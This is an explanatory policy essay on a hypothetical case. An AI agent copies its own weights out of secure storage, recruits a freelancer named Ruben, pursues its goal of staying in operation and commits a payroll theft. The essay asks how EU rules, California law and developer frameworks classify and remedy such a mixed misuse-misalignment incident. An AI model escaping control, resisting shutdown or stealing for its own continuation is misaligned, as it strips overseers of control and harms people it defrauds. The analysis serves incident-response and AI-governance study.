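Following the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is one way for a company to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets reporting deadlines by type of harm, and requires a report within five days of "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". The glossary defines (self-)exfiltration as the transfer of weights out of secure storage "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor".

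That "and/or" puts a mixed case in a single category. The same duty to report applies whether an agent lets itself out, an insider lets it out, or the two act together. The escape alone triggers the duty, so if the company noticed it quickly, the report would be due before the agent had robbed anybody. The company would probably have to report the theft as well, as a cyberattack.

What counts as serious is somewhat uncertain because the glossary doesn't define the word. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open. A developer could argue that one small theft, or one copy that soon shut down, isn't serious.

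The code also lists risks that companies must assess before release. "Loss of control" covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and Ruben's agent fits it well. "Cyber offence" covers enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, with particular concern about making them easier for malicious people. A theft at one payroll company fits that category poorly, although a series of such thefts might qualify under both headings.

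The European reports must cover the model in much more detail than the Californian ones. The first report must describe the chain of events and what the company intends to do. The final report must include a *root cause analysis*, which describes the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. A company could meet that requirement without working out why its model had the goal of staying in operation. But under the code, an incident is resolved only when the company has taken corrective measures, including measures to assess and reduce the related risks from the model. Arresting Ruben would not be enough to resolve the incident. Until it is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks.

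From 2 August 2026, the AI Act allowed the Commission to demand information, access to models and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall would take the model away from customers but leave the copy on Ruben's servers.

### What the companies' own policies cover

The main AI developers also publish safety policies. These are mostly forecasts: they list dangerous things a future model might be able to do and the safeguards the company would then need. They don't sort incidents, so placing Ruben's case in them takes some interpretation:

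| Policy | Part concerned with harmful people | Part concerned with the model's own conduct | Closest fit for Ruben's case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Safeguards against malicious users | Safeguards against a misaligned model | The misaligned model |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | Weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Reasoning abilities that could let a model undermine human control | Undermining human control |
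| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as rewritten in February 2026 | Help with chemical and biological weapons | Sabotage by AI systems with extensive access | Sabotage, loosely |

All three would probably classify the agent under misalignment, because each treats misuse as something a person does with a model. Their plans for misalignment are less developed than their plans for misuse. OpenAI's framework describes an AI system that copies itself, resists shutdown and gathers resources, which is close to what Ruben's agent does, but OpenAI is still researching this area and has not set fixed thresholds like those for hacking. Google DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory.

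OpenAI's policy may change, since The Next Web reports that the company is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also described to the Associated Press a new framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. This framework is closer to a real incident category, and Ruben's agent would meet its test before he answered the agent's first message.

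SB 53 gives these policies some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the ones they publish. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But each company writes its own policy, so it can limit its liability by promising less.

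### Two sets of remedies

A company that treats an incident as misuse will usually act against users. If it decides that the model is misaligned, it will work on the model or limit where the model runs:

| Remedy | Usual finding | Effect on the escaped agent | Effect on the model's other copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban the helper's account | Misuse | None | None |
| Check customers' identities | Misuse | Makes renting servers harder, if cloud providers do it | None |
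| Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Misuse | None | They refuse more requests from people |
| Refer the helper to the police | Misuse | Could cost it its servers | None |
| Retrain the model | Misalignment | None | Could remove the goal, if it works |
| Test the model for the same behaviour | Misalignment | None | Shows how common the problem is |
| Restrict where the model can run | Misalignment | None | Fewer chances to escape |
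| Withdraw the model | Misalignment | None | Stops them all while it lasts |

Banning Ruben doesn't affect the other copies, because the agent's goal is stored in the model's weights and every copy starts from the same weights. The ban only changes the company's list of customers, which never included Ruben. Suppose the model tries to escape once in every million long tasks and customers give it ten million such tasks a month, so the company should expect about ten attempts a month. Banning or jailing Ruben would not change that number, but retraining that removed 90% of the tendency would reduce it to about one.

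Retraining has the opposite limitation. It produces new weights for the company's own machines, but the escaped copy keeps the old ones. The quickest way to stop that copy is to have the cloud providers turn off Ruben's servers, and a company thinking only about retraining might ask them too late. A mixed case therefore needs both kinds of remedy, starting with the police or the cloud providers.

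Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a misuse remedy that does change the model, but it only helps when someone makes such a request. Nobody asked Ruben's agent to leave, so there was no request for it to refuse.

Police referrals are also not automatic. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it banned the account months earlier but judged that the case did not meet the threshold for a referral. A company that hesitates to report an ordinary user's threats may well hesitate to report a freelancer who isn't its customer and may have committed no crime.

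### Does blaming the helper divert effort?

The claim that the misuse label diverts effort from the model has three steps:

1. A developer has a limited number of people who can investigate an incident, and time they spend on the helper is time they don't spend on the model.
2. The developer would rather blame a user than its own training, so it has a reason to choose the misuse label.
3. Once the police have arrested somebody, the case looks finished and the pressure to find the cause fades.

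The first step is plausible for the few weeks after an incident, when the same engineers have to read the logs, answer the police and look for other escaped copies. There is no direct evidence, because developers don't generally publish how they divide their staff's time. The label could matter under the European code, which requires companies to allocate resources to incident work according to the severity of the incident and "the degree of involvement of their model". A company that has persuaded itself that Ruben was the main cause could use that wording to justify a smaller inquiry.

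The usual reply is that police and alignment researchers have separate budgets. This is less convincing for the company's own staff, who would face demands for records and interviews in a large investigation. The Tempe crash is some evidence for the reply, though Uber had unusually strong reasons to fix its car quickly.

The evidence for the second step is better. In November 2025, OpenAI responded to a lawsuit by the parents of a California teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT by arguing that his "misuse" had contributed to his death. A developer facing damages clearly can blame misuse. But OpenAI had by then added parental controls and updated its model's responses to people in distress, so blaming a user didn't stop it from working on the model. The lawsuit and the press coverage may have prompted it to do both.

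OpenAI had nobody outside the company to blame for the Hugging Face attack, and its blog post mentioned a need to "further strengthen our model's alignment", along with better cyber protections and monitoring, KQED reported. One would expect that from a company in this position, and it doesn't show what OpenAI would have written if it could have blamed an outsider.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A company that publicly blamed Ruben while its own logs showed that the agent had left unprompted might break this rule. It would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, and it could argue that a payroll theft has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

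Whether a case closes after an arrest depends mostly on who else is handling it. Under the European code, the developer must keep reporting until it has dealt with the risk from the model, whatever happens to the helper. In California, Ruben's case probably falls below the reporting threshold, so the police file might be the only official record. No American body is required to investigate AI incidents the way the NTSB was required to investigate the Tempe crash, and there is no real mixed case to show whether anyone would keep looking for the cause.

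Another reply to the diversion claim is that a prosecution can produce evidence about the AI system, if the police share it. The European code slightly encourages developers to use this evidence, because it requires them to review police reports, among other sources, for information about serious incidents.

The other reply is that one incident can have two files, one for misuse and one for misalignment. Neither SB 53 nor the European code makes anyone choose between them, and a report to a regulator doesn't prevent a prosecution. The code also states that reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing", so a company has one less reason to put all the blame on Ruben. This seems the strongest reply, because it makes the choice of label much less important. But it works only if there is a second file, and in California there may not be one.

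The diversion claim is plausible inside a developer but largely unproven. A regulator could address most of the concern by requiring an account of the model's behaviour in every mixed case, whether or not anyone is arrested.

### When the wrong diagnosis makes things worse

A wrong label could also lead engineers to make the wrong change to the model. Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that several common alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier. Their argument concerns a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at practically all intellectual work, but they think the same tradeoff might exist in milder form today.

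An AI system that doesn't reliably do what anybody wants is hard to use for a complicated crime. Alignment techniques make AI systems more predictable and more useful, including to criminals. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the preferred ones. Developers use this to make models helpful, honest and harmless. The harmlessness training is meant to stop criminals, but they can often get round it with clever prompts or remove it with a little more training, which leaves them with a helpful model.

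*Representation engineering* changes a model's behaviour by adding patterns to its internal activity while it runs. Engineers can use it to make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, and anyone with access to the model's internals can use it to do the opposite. Ordinary users lack that access because they can only write prompts, but anyone who holds the weights can do everything the developer can.

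Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject the stronger claim that alignment must increase misuse. A system aligned with the interests of everyone affected would not help one person dominate the rest, and a capable system with the goal of resisting misuse might be good at resisting it. They call their conclusion about existing techniques speculative and note that they considered only a few. Their case rests on how the techniques work, since nobody has measured how much any of them adds to catastrophic misuse.

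If they are right, a wrong diagnosis can do harm. Suppose engineers see Ruben's tenth of the earnings and conclude that he talked the agent into crime. They might train the model to be more *robust*, meaning that its behaviour stays stable when people try to manipulate it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think robustness is less likely than other techniques to help misusers, but that a perfectly robust system can't be redirected, which is a problem if its goals are already bad. Ruben's agent already had the goal of staying in operation when it wrote to him, so the training could make that goal harder to remove.

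Engineers could also make the opposite mistake and treat misuse as misalignment. If a committed supporter secretly told the agent to escape and the engineers never found her instructions, they might decide that the model was misaligned and train it to follow instructions more closely and to accept correction, a property called *corrigibility*. That training would make the agent more obedient to the next supporter.

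Corrigibility carries a risk even when the diagnosis is right. If a later, more corrigible version also escaped and ended up on Ruben's servers, he might be able to give it new goals of his own, and the case really would be misuse. Developers probably still want corrigible models, because they can't fix a model that resists changes, but corrigibility gives them more reason to guard the weights.

Measures that reduce both risks are the safest choice while the diagnosis is uncertain. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest outside testing before release, clearer liability and *know-your-customer* rules, which make companies verify whom they are serving. Ruben's agent needed him because of such rules. None of these measures changes the agent's goal, so the developer still has to find out where that goal came from.
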